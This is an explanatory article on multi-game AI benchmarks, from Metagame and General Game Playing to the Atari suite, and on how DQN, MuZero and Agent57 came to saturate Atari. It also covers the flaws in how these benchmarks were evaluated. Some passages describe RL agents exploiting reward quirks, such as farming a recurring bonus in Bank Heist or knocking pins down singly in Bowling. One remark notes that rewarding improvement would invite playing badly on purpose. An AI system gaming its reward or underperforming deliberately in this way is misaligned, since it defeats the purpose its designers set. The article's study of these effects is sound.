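# Why multi-game tests of general AI lost influence, and what language model evaluation took from them

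## What multi-game contests tested and how they worked

In a multi-game contest, one computer program must play many games, some or all of them unknown to its developers beforehand. A game suite is a fixed, published set of games that researchers share as a benchmark, such as the several dozen Atari games that became a standard in the 2010s. From 2005 to about 2020, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) used both to find out whether a system could handle a wide range of tasks or had specialised in one. Attention then shifted to language models, which learn from large amounts of text to write their own, and to tests made of written questions. People who test language models still have to decide what to keep hidden, how much practice to allow and how to combine scores from unlike tasks. Designers of game contests faced the same decisions years earlier and settled them in different ways.

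### Why one strong game program was not enough

In 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Researchers had once argued that serious progress on chess would bring insights and techniques useful for real-world problems. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) answers that argument with "well, no". Most commentators on the match concluded that a simple search algorithm and a massive database had been enough, so chess did not require intelligence after all. Schaul and his co-authors are wary of this reasoning because critics tend to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence as soon as a computer can do it. Even if one rejects the reasoning, the match left a gap in the evidence, since Deep Blue could not play checkers and its victory gave no indication of how much work a checkers version would take.

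Pell (1992) had explained this gap in *METAGAME*, five years before the match. A contest between programs treats winning as a sign of intelligence. A person who wins at chess did the thinking, but when a program wins, its programmer may have done most of it by studying the game and building the results in. For example, fast search is a general technique, but a chess program also needs a function that estimates how good a position is, and a human has to choose what goes into it.

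Pell, then at the University of Cambridge, made the point with a thought experiment. A researcher will soon receive the rules of some game, has a fixed time to write a program for it, and will earn money for each win against strong players. Experts on game programs can offer little useful advice. "If the game is chess, use the best chess program" works only for games the experts thought to list. A researcher told to "search deeply" must still work out what a good position looks like. Machine learning did not help much either, because most learning programs of the time improved by playing or watching players who were already good. Two beginner chess programs that played only each other would rarely move a pawn all the way across the board to turn it into a queen, so neither would discover that an unobstructed pawn is valuable.

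Pell's remedy was to keep judging programs by whether they won, but on games their programmers could not prepare for. In Metagame, a generator produces new games within a broad class, and the programs receive the rules and play one another without human help. Pell built such a generator and described it in *METAGAME in Symmetric Chess-Like Games* (1992). It draws board sizes, piece movements and other features from probability distributions, and its class of games includes most aspects of chess, checkers, Chinese chess and shogi. He preferred a public generator to human game designers because entrants would have to guess the designers' tastes, though he accepted that some generated games might be dull. He suggested allowing 24 hours to analyse the rules, 20 minutes to play each game and 3 minutes between games, but called these limits arbitrary. He also recognised that the class was still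 narrow enough for a naive but fast program to outplay more sophisticated ones.

Schaul and colleagues reached a similar proposal from theory. They started from a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 equated intelligence with the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the intelligence Υ of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a simple environment counts for more than a complicated one. Nobody can calculate the sum, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. The definition also ignores time, so an agent that takes a million years per move scores the same as one that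 makes the same moves instantly.

To make the measure usable, Schaul and colleagues restricted the environments to games, which have scores, run quickly and require many different skills. They replaced K with the length of the game's description plus the logarithm of its running time, and they gave the agent a time budget. They proposed estimating the sum by drawing games at random, favoring those with short descriptions, and averaging the agent's results. The estimate improves as the test runs longer. Within its time budget for each game, the agent can explore without being scored until it chooses to start the scored phase, and it cannot switch back. Rewarding improvement instead would encourage agents to play badly on purpose at first.

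Schaul and colleagues argue that randomly drawn games can still rank agents even if most of the games are trivial or impossible, since every competent agent passes the trivial ones and every agent fails the impossible ones. They concede more to the objection that the test may measure only a narrow set of skills. The range of skills tested depends on the game description language, a notation for defining a complete game in a short text, which an interpreter program turns into a playable version. If the language can express only board games, the test covers only board games. The 2011 paper is a proposal without an experiment, but this limit applies to the real contests too.

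### General Game Playing: the rules arrive at the start

The International General Game Playing Competition (GGP) began in 2005, organised mainly by a group at Stanford University. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) describes how a match runs. A central program, the game manager, sends each player a start message containing the player's role (such as white or black), the complete rules, and two time limits: a start clock for studying the rules before play and a play clock for each move. Players deliberate for tens of seconds per move. On every turn, the manager collects the moves, updates the position and tells all players what the others did. When the game ends, the rules determine how many points each player gets.

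Players receive the rules as logical statements in a language called GDL. The rules specify the starting position, which moves are legal in a given position, what position results from a set of moves, when the game ends and what each outcome is worth. Tic-tac-toe takes fewer than 50 lines and chess several hundred. The organisers wrote or selected the games themselves, although Pell had preferred using a generator. They favoured variations on familiar games, such as checkers on a cylindrical board or tic-tac-toe on nine boards in parallel.

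Between 10 and 15 programs entered each year. A preliminary round included single-player puzzles and games for two or more players, and the best eight teams went on to a playoff at a major AI conference. Each pair of teams in the playoff typically played three different games, and the winner advanced.

Because a GGP player has the full rules, it can work out the consequences of any move before making it, so tree search is the natural method. The program works through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on, building a tree of future positions, and picks the move that leads to the best ones. Chess has more than 10^40 positions, too many to search, so the program has to stop partway and estimate how good the positions it has reached are.

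Early entrants estimated which moves were good using rules of thumb that hold in many games, such as "restrict the opponent's moves". Cluneplayer, the first winner, used the start clock (the time allowed before the first move) to work out which rules suited the game. This failed badly in the 2006 final, a variant of checkers with forced moves. Cluneplayer had chosen to focus on limiting its opponent's options, and the best way it found to do so was to give away its own pieces.

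Monte Carlo tree search largely removed the need to guess what a good position looks like. The program plays out many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end, averages the results for each candidate move, and spends more of its simulations on the moves that look promising. It needs only the rules and a fast computer. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won with this method in 2007, 2008 and 2012, and by 2013 almost every entrant used some version of it. Success in GGP therefore showed breadth across games with known rules. It showed much less about learning, and Schaul and colleagues had criticised the format because a program with a complete description of the game can reason about it and never has to learn from experience.

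### General Video Game AI: hidden rules and a simulator

The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI) started in 2014 and withheld the games' rules. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) explains the motive with the example of an earlier contest in simulated car racing. Over more than five years, the entries there got faster through more and more engineering specific to that one game. The GVGAI organisers wanted to make such engineering impossible, so they designed a new set of games for every event and had entrants submit their programs without knowing the games.

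The games are simple two-dimensional arcade games on a grid. Designers describe each one in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), specifying its objects, what happens when two of them collide, and how the game ends. The competing program is not given this description. At each step it receives the current score, its own position and health, the positions of other objects with a type number for each, and a history of collisions. This information might show that an object of type 5 is two squares away, but not whether touching it scores points or kills the player.

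In the original planning track, the program can test actions before choosing one, because it has a simulator, which the organisers call a forward model. The program copies the current state of the game, applies an action to the copy and checks the result. It can repeat this as often as time permits, but it has only 1 second to prepare and 40 milliseconds for each move. A program that takes between 40 and 50 milliseconds does nothing on that turn, and the organisers disqualify any program that takes longer.

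Each set contains ten games with five levels each. Entrants practise on public sets. A private validation set, with the games' names hidden, gives them a preliminary ranking, and a private test set decides the result after the deadline. For each game, the organisers rank the entries by how often they win, then by score, then by length of play. The top ten receive 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the highest total over all ten games wins. An enormous score in one game therefore earns no more than 25 points. The points are purely relative, so a field of weak programs receives the same total as a field of strong ones.

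The simulator made tree search effective here too. In 2014 a variant of tree search won, and the plain Monte Carlo tree search program that the organisers supplied as an example came third of 18.

A learning track followed in 2017, in which programs could not use the simulator. They had five minutes to practise on three levels of each game, and the organisers scored them on ten attempts at each of the other two levels. A year later the organisers published the three games in use and let entrants train for as long as they liked, keeping only some levels secret instead of whole games.

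### The Arcade Learning Environment: screens and practice

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is a suite of games, not a contest. It connects an emulator of the Atari 2600, a 1977 console, to a standard interface for AI programs (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, *The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012; published in a journal in 2013). The program receives the screen as a grid of 160 by 210 coloured pixels and chooses among 18 actions: nine joystick positions, each with or without the button. It isn't given the rules or a list of objects. Its reward is any change in the game's score.

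This is the usual set-up for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. In the original ALE experiments, a program played 5,000 practice games of each title and then 500 scored games with learning turned off. Each game lasted up to five minutes, so practice on one title could take about 17 days of continuous play. Bellemare and colleagues repeated the procedure 30 times for each title and averaged the results.

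Under their protocol, researchers were to tune their methods on only five games, then run them, ideally once, on 50 others that Bellemare and colleagues had drawn at random from a list of 123 suitable titles. This split immediately revealed that one method, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games and far worse on the 50 new ones. But the test games were commercial products that anyone could obtain and study, and only self-restraint kept researchers from tuning on them. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed that evaluation practices had diverged widely by then.

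ALE can also save and restore the state of a game, which lets a program use the emulator as a simulator, as in GVGAI. Bellemare and colleagues tested this too. In the submarine game Seaquest, the best learning program averaged 665 points, while a tree search with access to the emulator scored 5,132 but took roughly 15 seconds of computation per action. The better of their two search methods beat every learning program and every simple baseline on 49 of 55 games. Atari scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the program could look ahead.

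Adding up results was the remaining difficulty, since one game pays out in tens of points and another in thousands. Bellemare and colleagues rescaled each score s by the formula

z = (s − min) / (max − min)

where min and max are reference scores for that game. Later researchers settled on the human-normalised score, which sets random play at 0% and a reference human at 100%. The choice of human matters a great deal. The 2012 paper gives results for a beginner who had never played Atari games, and they make a convenient illustration. One of the learning programs scored 6,459 in H.E.R.O., where random play earned 712 and the beginner 6,087, which comes to 107%. The same program's 665 in Seaquest, against 108 for random play and 156 for the beginner, comes to about 1,160%. An average of the two would mostly reflect how poorly one novice played Seaquest. Bellemare and colleagues met the same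 problem with their own reference scores, where a single game, Zaxxon, made one method look far better than the others on average. They recommended looking at the median and the full distribution as well.

### What the formats had in common

All three formats, to different degrees, required one program to play every game, tested it on tasks its developers had not seen, and scored it across many games.

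| | General Game Playing | GVGAI, planning track | Arcade Learning Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the program receives | Full rules in a formal language | Objects and score, plus a simulator | Screen pixels and score |
| Time or practice | A start clock, then tens of seconds per move | 1 second, then 40 milliseconds per move | 5,000 practice games per title |
| Tasks unseen by the authors | Yes, until the match starts | Yes, in a private test set | By convention only |
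| One program for all games | Yes | Yes | One method, trained afresh on each game |
| Score over many games | Wins in a playoff | Ranking points over ten games | Rescaled scores over 55 games |

The entry on practice explains the one below it about a single program. A GGP or GVGAI entrant had to handle a new game within seconds, using whatever its developers had built into it. An ALE method learned each game separately, so a good result over 50 games meant that one method could produce 50 programs, each trained for a single game. This kind of generality saves researchers from designing a new program for every game, but it is weaker than one program being able to play 50 games it has never seen.

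### How to tell whether a lesson passed on

Later tests resemble these formats in many ways, but resemblance alone does not show that they derive from them, since anyone who wants an honest test will eventually think of hiding the questions. Showing that a lesson passed from one test to another requires at least one of three kinds of evidence: the later authors cite the earlier work as a source for their design, the same people worked on both, or the later test reuses games or code from the earlier one.

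GVGAI meets all three conditions. *General video game playing*, by Levine, Congdon and colleagues, presented the idea as an extension of General Game Playing (GGP). Schaul and Togelius, who wrote the 2011 proposal with one other researcher, also co-wrote *The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition* with Perez, Samothrakis and colleagues. The competition's software is a Java version of a framework that Schaul had written in Python. Metagame's influence on GGP is nearly as clear. Bellemare and colleagues credit Pell with strongly influencing the design of the GGP competition, and Pell helped to launch it.

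The contests' influence on ALE is harder to establish. Bellemare and colleagues cite Pell, GGP and the 2011 proposal, but mainly to place their own work beside them, and they point out that ALE, unlike GGP, does not assume a logical description of the game. They trace the concerns they address to a different source, a 2011 paper by Shimon Whiteson and colleagues on the difficulties of testing reinforcement learning programs for generality. Bellemare and colleagues wrote none of the earlier proposals, and ALE's games came from commercial cartridges. The link from the contests to ALE is therefore fairly weak, since it rests on citation alone. Later work that does not even cite the contests solved the same problem independently, however similar the result.

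## How deep reinforcement learning exhausted the Atari suite

Bellemare and colleagues split the games in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) into tuning games and test games. This split was a weaker safeguard than it may seem, because a learning method still trained on every test game. Only the researchers' own decisions, such as the method's design and learning rate, had to be final before they saw any results on the test games.

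Machado and colleagues found that by 2017 researchers were applying the split inconsistently. Some chose their settings using the whole suite, and some tuned them separately for each game. Machado and colleagues wanted to restore the split because a standard suite of only 60 games encourages researchers to develop methods that suit those games in particular. Researchers instead settled on a fixed list, usually of 57 published games. They trained a neural network from scratch on each game and reported how well it played that game. By convention they used the same method and settings for the whole list, but they could revise the method as often as they liked after seeing its results.

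Long training times probably helped keep the list of games fixed. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, estimated that training on one game took about a week on one graphics processor, so a full run over 61 games took more than a year of processor time. A laboratory that kept the same games could copy earlier scores from published papers instead of retraining every earlier method on new games for comparison.

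### DQN: learning to play from pixels

Deep reinforcement learning is reinforcement learning that uses a neural network. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind applied it to Atari games. Earlier learning programs for ALE had relied on features that people designed, such as a record of which colours appear in which part of the screen. Their program, DQN (for "deep Q-network"), had to learn useful features from the pixels.

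For each decision, the program shrinks the latest four frames to 84 by 84 grey pixels each and passes them to the network together, because a single frame does not show which way anything is moving. For each available action, the network outputs a number, Q, which estimates how much reward will follow if the program takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for somewhat less than immediate ones. The program normally takes the action with the highest Q and repeats it for four frames. It chooses some actions at random so that it keeps trying new things, and the share of random actions falls from 100% to 10% over the first million frames.

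Training rests on a condition that correct estimates satisfy on average:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the resulting situation. The maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Training adjusts the network to bring the left side closer to the right. When a torpedo hits an enemy in the submarine game Seaquest and earns points, the estimate for the moment just before the hit rises first, and further training raises the estimates for the moves that led up to it. In a trained network, Mnih and colleagues saw the estimate jump when an enemy appeared, peak as the torpedo was about to hit, and then fall back.

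Earlier researchers had found that this kind of learning could fail badly when combined with a neural network. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and the program's current behavior determines what it learns from next. If it mostly moves left, most of its examples come from the left side of the screen. DQN therefore stores its latest million frames in a "replay memory" and trains on small random samples from it, which mixes old experience with new. During training, it also counts every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1, so the same settings can work in games with very different scoring. A second version, published in 2015, makes training more stable by calculating the right-hand side of the equation with a separate copy of the network that is updated less often.

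The 2013 experiments covered seven games, with 10 million frames of practice on each. That is about two days of play if each frame is one of the console's 60 per second. The settings were the same for all seven games, except that in Space Invaders the program repeated each action for three frames instead of four, because at four the blinking lasers were invisible. Three of the seven games came from the original ALE tuning set, and the experiments had no separate test set.

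### How a good average can hide a failed game

For each game, the human-normalised score is

(agent − random) / (human − random)

Suppose an agent scores 500%, 120% and 10% on three games. Its mean is 210% and its median is 120%, both above human level, although it has barely begun to learn the third game. One remedy is to count the games above 100%, which gives two out of three. Another is to cap every score at 100% before averaging, which gives 70%.

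The same thing happens with DQN's results from 2013. The paper gives raw scores, and the last column below follows from them.

| Game | Random play | Human | DQN | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 10% |
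| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 6% |

On a scale where random play is 0% and the human score is 100%, DQN's mean score across the seven games in "Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2013) was 143% and its median was 53%. DQN beat the human on three games and scored far below the human on another three. Mnih and colleagues attributed the low scores to those games requiring strategies that extend over a long time.

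The human here was a player whom Mnih and colleagues describe as an expert, and the human score is this player's median after around two hours of play on each game. In Seaquest, the older learning program scored about 1,160% when compared with a beginner, but only 2% when compared with this player.

By 2015, DQN beat the human reference in 29 of 49 games, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). The 2015 DQN work made 200 million frames per game the standard amount of training, which Machado and colleagues equate to about 38 days of continuous play.

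### MuZero: planning without the emulator

Tree search had beaten learning in the original ALE experiments, but it needed access to the emulator. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), also at DeepMind, introduced MuZero, a program that learns its own substitute for the emulator and searches with that.

The learned model has three parts. The first turns the last 32 frames and actions into an internal state, a set of numbers. The second takes an internal state and a possible action and predicts the next internal state and the immediate reward. The third estimates, from any internal state, which actions are likely to be good and how much future reward to expect. The model is trained only to predict rewards, good moves and future scores, so the internal state can omit scenery that doesn't affect them and need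 not contain enough information to redraw the screen.

Before each decision in an Atari game, MuZero runs 50 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search inside its learned model. The network trains on the search results and gradually learns to pick, without searching, the moves that search would have found. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that, after training, MuZero played Atari well with a single simulation per move and gained nothing from more than about 100, whereas extra search helped far more in Go. They also trained a version on Ms. Pac-Man that used Q-learning and no search, and it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Search in Atari therefore seems to have mattered more for learning than for choosing moves after training.

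MuZero trained on 20 billion frames per game, equivalent to more than ten years of play, in 12 hours. Its median human-normalised score over 57 games was 2,041% and its mean 4,999%, both records at the time. The same method matched the best existing program in chess, shogi and Go, with separate training for each game, as in Atari. But it beat the human reference in only 51 of the 57 Atari games. It scored about 27,000% in Beam Rider but did no better than random play in Venture.

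### Agent57: the games that were left

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on the games that earlier agents had failed to learn. Those agents tended either to do extremely well on a game or to learn almost nothing. R2D2, a DeepMind agent from 2018, scored above the human reference in 52 games after 37.5 billion frames but failed badly on some of the rest.

Most of the failures occurred in games where rewards were hard to reach or came late. In Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye and Venture, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first point, so until then a program that learns from reward has nothing to learn from. In Skiing, the reward comes only at the end of the run and includes a five-second penalty for every missed gate, so the program has to work out which much earlier actions caused a bad total.

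Agent57 extends an earlier DeepMind agent called Never Give Up, which adds an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. One part of that reward is for situations that are new within the current playthrough, and the other is for those that are new over the whole of training. Agent57 learns 32 ways of playing at once. Some give heavy weight to the novelty reward and focus on the near future, while others give novelty little weight and include rewards much further ahead.

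Badia and colleagues made three main changes:

- They estimated game rewards and novelty rewards with separate networks. In a small test room containing one coin, a single network had trouble learning both to fetch the coin, which ended the game, and to avoid it in order to keep exploring.
- They added a controller that chooses among the 32 ways of playing according to the scores each has recently produced. In Skiing it soon settled on a long horizon. Imposing that horizon on every game made training unstable.
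- They doubled the length of the sequences over which the network learns to connect events, which helped especially in the space game Solaris.

With these changes, Agent57 exceeded the human reference in all 57 games. It did so in 51 games within the first 5 billion frames, but took 78 billion frames in Skiing, the last game. Playing 78 billion frames at normal speed would take about 41 years.

| System | Games above the human reference | Practice per game | Equivalent playing time |
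|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2013) | 3 of 7 | 10 million frames | about 2 days |
| DQN (2015) | 29 of 49 | 200 million frames | about 38 days |
| MuZero (2019) | 51 of 57 | 20 billion frames | over 10 years |
| Agent57 (2020) | 57 of 57 | 78 billion frames until the last game | about 41 years |

Badia and colleagues calculate that MuZero still had the higher mean score, 5,662% to Agent57's 4,766% (their figures for MuZero are somewhat higher than those in its own paper). When each game's score is capped at 100%, Agent57 leads with a mean of 100% to MuZero's 90%. The capped mean is the better measure of breadth, though it depends heavily on the human reference scores. In Skiing the reference player was close to perfect, so even the best possible run would score only about 108%.

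### Memorised moves and inconsistent protocols

The Atari 2600 has no source of randomness. A game always starts in the same state, and the same joystick movements lead to the same result, so a program can get a high score by memorising a sequence of movements without reacting to the screen. Machado and colleagues tested this with a program called the Brute, which records every sequence it has tried and replays the best one with occasional random changes. An earlier version had beaten the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 games.

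Machado and colleagues then introduced "sticky actions", which give the emulator a 25% chance at every step of ignoring the new action and repeating the previous one. The Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 in the game Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN's score barely changed, going from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders. So DQN was responding to the screen. Scores on the original suite had not distinguished it from a program that memorised its actions, and the Brute had scored higher in both games.

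Smaller differences between papers also made published scores hard to compare. Some researchers ended a practice game when the player lost a life, which gives the program extra information about danger, while others waited until the game was over. Some gave their program only the actions that have an effect in a particular game. Many reported the best result from all of training, which overstates performance because it picks the luckiest of many noisy measurements. Badia and colleagues still did this for Agent57, although they first averaged over 50 games and several training runs.

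Toromanoff and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They retrained Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN, under the rules that Machado and colleagues recommend. On a scale where 100% is the human world record, its median score fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. That drop is nearly as large as the gain of about 1.8 points from replacing DQN with Rainbow under identical rules.

Time limits distorted the scores too. Most papers stopped a game after 30 minutes, but Machado and colleagues stopped it after five. In an easy game such as Atlantis, the agent never dies, so its score grows with the time allowed. Several leading agents had almost identical scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because they had all reached the time limit. In Asterix, the score counter returns to zero at one million, so a nearly perfect player could end with any total below that.

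### Which human?

Toromanoff and colleagues also objected that the human reference player in the 2015 DQN paper was a beginner, although Mnih and colleagues had described their player in 2013 as an expert. Toromanoff's team looked up the world records for 58 games, which have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,000% on the usual human-normalised scale. An agent described as "superhuman" in an Atari paper could therefore have scored a small fraction of what people had achieved.

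When they made the world record the 100% mark, their own agent, Rainbow-IQN, had a median score of only 3.1% and beat the record in 4 of the 58 games. They had presented it as the best agent available for the standard amount of practice. Some of the failures came from the way such agents learn. DQN and its close relatives treat every gain as +1, so a strike in Bowling is worth no more than a single pin, and the agent learned to knock the pins down one by one. In Bank Heist, it found a bonus that reappeared whenever it changed level and spent the rest of the game collecting it.

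The comparison with records is harsh because a record is the best game anyone has registered, sometimes after hours of continuous play, whereas the agents' scores are averages over 100 games. Toromanoff and colleagues also stopped training at 200 million frames and wrote before MuZero and Agent57, whose medians on the usual scale were roughly half that of the world records. Still, Badia and colleagues treated the human reference as a mark of reasonable play and agreed that every existing agent was far from optimal in some games. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) continued the argument after Agent57 and proposed that a superhuman agent should beat people in both its final score and how quickly it learns.

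### What was saturated

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that the scores no longer distinguish them. One measure on the Atari suite, the number of games passed, reached that point in 2020, since no later agent could improve on 57 out of 57. Average scores, world records and the amount of practice could still separate agents, and Badia and colleagues stated that their result did not end Atari research. But the number of games passed had been the simplest way to judge whether one method could cope with every game, which was the question behind the suite.

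The list of games was fixed and public, so Badia and colleagues could name the games that earlier agents had failed, identify what made them hard, and check their improvements on ten difficult ones. None of the improvements is specific to a single game, but known failures guided what they chose to add. This is a mild form of Pell's worry that the programmer does part of the thinking. Hundreds of other Atari games were available for a fresh test, but the main result covers only the published 57.

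Agents also had almost unlimited practice, and the general method produced a specialist network for each game, so the one that mastered Skiing would have had to start again on Pong. Machado and colleagues had noted in 2017 that attempts to carry knowledge from one Atari game to another were limited to about a dozen games, most of them similar. By comparison, an entrant in the General Video Game AI planning contest had one second to prepare for a game that its developers had never seen. Agent57's Atari result therefore gives little indication of how it would have done in that contest.

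Later agents needed much less practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57 scored about 3,100 in the game Alien after a billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion. The paper's new agent, MEME, reached 41,000 after 200 million frames. Even 200 million frames is more than a month of play, and other tests allow far less.

### The suite in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning researchers still use Atari heavily. *JAXtari* (2026) describes ALE as the field's most-used benchmark and rebuilds its games so that they run faster and researchers can edit them. By editing a game, researchers can test whether an agent learned the intended goal or something that merely coincided with it during training. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies which on-screen objects influence an agent in four Atari games. One experiment recolours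 the bricks in Breakout to test whether the agent can still play.

The hardest games also remain useful for comparing methods when training is more restricted. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) tests a new agent, Wayfarer, on the ten difficult games that Badia and colleagues selected. Wayfarer learns from a single copy of the game, whereas Agent57 learned from many copies at once. As Machado and colleagues recommended, the experiments use sticky actions and all 18 joystick actions, and the agent gets no signal when it loses a life.

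More recently, researchers have used the suite to test models that did not learn by playing Atari. *AtariBench* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take in images and text, on 20 of the games. The emulator pauses while the model chooses its next actions, because in a game such as Assault an enemy shot reaches the player about 0.2 seconds after it appears.

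## Why contests that were never beaten also ended

General Game Playing (GGP) and General Video Game AI (GVGAI) declined even though deep reinforcement learning never mastered them. It never won a recorded GGP championship, and in GVGAI it rarely won on levels it had not seen. Mastery by deep reinforcement learning is a common explanation for the decline of multi-game tests, and it is roughly right for the Atari suite, where Agent57 exceeded the human reference in all 57 games.

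An abandoned test, unlike a saturated one, might still tell the best systems apart, but people have stopped running it, so nobody knows how later systems would have done.

### The last championships

The last recorded winner of the GGP championship was WoodStock, a program from the CRIL laboratory at Artois University in France, which won in August 2016. CRIL's announcement, *Woodstock wins the General Game Playing international competition* (2016), credits the program to Eric Piette's doctoral work. The list of champions in the Wikipedia article *General game playing* also ends there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game Playing* (Goldwaser and Thielscher, 2020) still calls WoodStock the most recent winner, but relies on a Stanford web page consulted in April 2018. The textbook *Learning to Play* describes the Stanford group as still hosting competitions, so the 2016 championship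 is best read as the last known edition, not as an announced end to the series.

Four different programs won the last four championships: TurboTurtle in 2013, Sancho in 2014, Galvanise in 2015 and WoodStock in 2016. According to Goldwaser and Thielscher, every winner from 2007 on used a form of Monte Carlo tree search except WoodStock, which used constraint satisfaction, a method of reasoning about which combinations of values the rules permit.

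Programs beat GGP early in the sense that they came to outplay people. IEEE Spectrum reported after the 2014 championship that programs had struggled against people in a "Carbon versus Silicon" match in 2005, and that people had never won since. But the contest compared programs with one another and had no maximum score, and it continued for about a decade after people stopped winning.

GVGAI lasted longer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* (Rodriguez Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues, 2018) counts more than 200 programs submitted to its planning tracks. The learning track, which withheld the simulator, was always much smaller. *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) covers all five years of the learning track. The table combines that paper's account with the organisers' survey, which lists planning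 winners up to 2018.

| Year | Single-player planning winners | Learning track entries | Top of the learning track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | OLETS (18 participants) | – | – |
| 2015 | YOLOBOT, Return42, YBCriber | – | – |
| 2016 | YOLOBOT, MaastCTS2 | – | – |
| 2017 | YOLOBOT | 4 | kkunan |
| 2018 | YOLOBOT | 2 | fraBot-RL-Sarsa |
| 2019 | – | 2, then 3 | mballa, then a random player |
| 2020 | – | 5 | Xybb |
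| 2021 | – | 0 | – |

Other tracks, in which programs designed content instead of playing, faded even faster. Four teams entered the contest for generating levels in 2016, but only one entered in 2017, so the organisers cancelled it. Nobody entered a contest for generating rules that year.

### How far GVGAI was from solved

Even with a simulator, the best planning programs rarely won more than about half of their games in a competition set, and in many games they almost never won. Across the more than 100 single-player games then available, the many variants of Monte Carlo tree search and evolutionary planning struggled to reach a 25% win rate. Perez-Liebana and colleagues, who report these figures, wrote that the field's hardest problem was probably raising performance across a large share of the games.

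The 40-millisecond limit on each move was not the main obstacle. In one experiment, a researcher gave tree search up to 30 times the usual computation. Results improved only marginally, mostly because the program lost less often rather than because it won more. Other changes tended to help in some games and hurt in others. For example, making a program repeat each action for several steps let it look further ahead and win some games that no algorithm had won before, but made it play worse in others.

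YOLOBOT, which won four of the single-player contests, handled this variety by switching methods. It first checked whether the game involved chance. If not, it searched for a complete solution by always extending the most promising sequence of moves so far. Otherwise, it used Monte Carlo tree search. When its developers entered a version in the learning track, they had to replace the simulator with their own model of object collisions, which worked badly, and the program performed poorly.

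Deep reinforcement learning did little better there. In 2018 the organisers ran DQN for comparison. It scored 61.5 points on one hidden level, beating the 41.7 scored by OLETS, a planning program with access to the simulator, but that level closely resembled one of the training levels. On the same game's other two hidden levels, DQN scored −1 and 0.3. The organisers did not run it on the third game because the levels had different screen sizes and the network needed a fixed size.

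At the second 2019 event, a program that chose its actions at random finished first of four. This was partly because the organisers ranked programs by average score before counting wins. The random program won 9 of 180 games, while mballa, which finished second, won 20. But even mballa's win rate was only 11%. The results were too low to rank the entrants reliably, which is the opposite problem to saturation.

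Hu and colleagues blamed the failures on large differences between training and test levels, and on entrants feeding whole screenshots into their networks. For 2020 the organisers therefore made the hidden levels by changing or combining training levels, and kept the screen size constant within each game. Five programs entered, and only Xybb beat the random player, with 10 wins in 180 games. Xybb was an early version of Hu and colleagues' own method, which gives the network two views centred on the player's character, one of the whole screen and one of the few squares around it. They reasoned that a character's immediate surroundings are more likely than a whole map to recur on a new level. In their experiments the two views improved play on most unseen levels, so learning programs could make some progress on the task, but nobody entered the contest in 2021.

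### Learning against planning on eight games

Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2018. They connected GVGAI to Gym, a standard interface from OpenAI that many reinforcement learning programs already used. They trained three methods: DQN, an improved version of it, and A2C, which learns from several copies of a game at once. Each method practiced for one million frames per game, all on the first level. The table compares the best score from these three methods with the best score from three planning methods in an earlier study.

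| Game | Random play | Best planning score | Best learning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 52 | 80.4 | 77 |
| Wait For Breakfast | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Frogs | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Missile Command | −2.2 | 6.8 | 8 |
| Seaquest | 17.2 | 638.2 | 1,200 |
| Boulder Dash | 1.4 | 16.4 | 15.5 |
| Zelda | −5.2 | 7.6 | 6 |
| Superman | 4 | 6,699 | 800 |

Planning did better in five games and learning in two. Frogs shows why learning programs failed at some games. It gives one point for winning and none before that, the same difficulty as in Montezuma's Revenge. A planner with a simulator only has to look far enough ahead to find a win. Learning programs do well at Freeway, a similar Atari game, and Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues attribute this to the points it awards during play.

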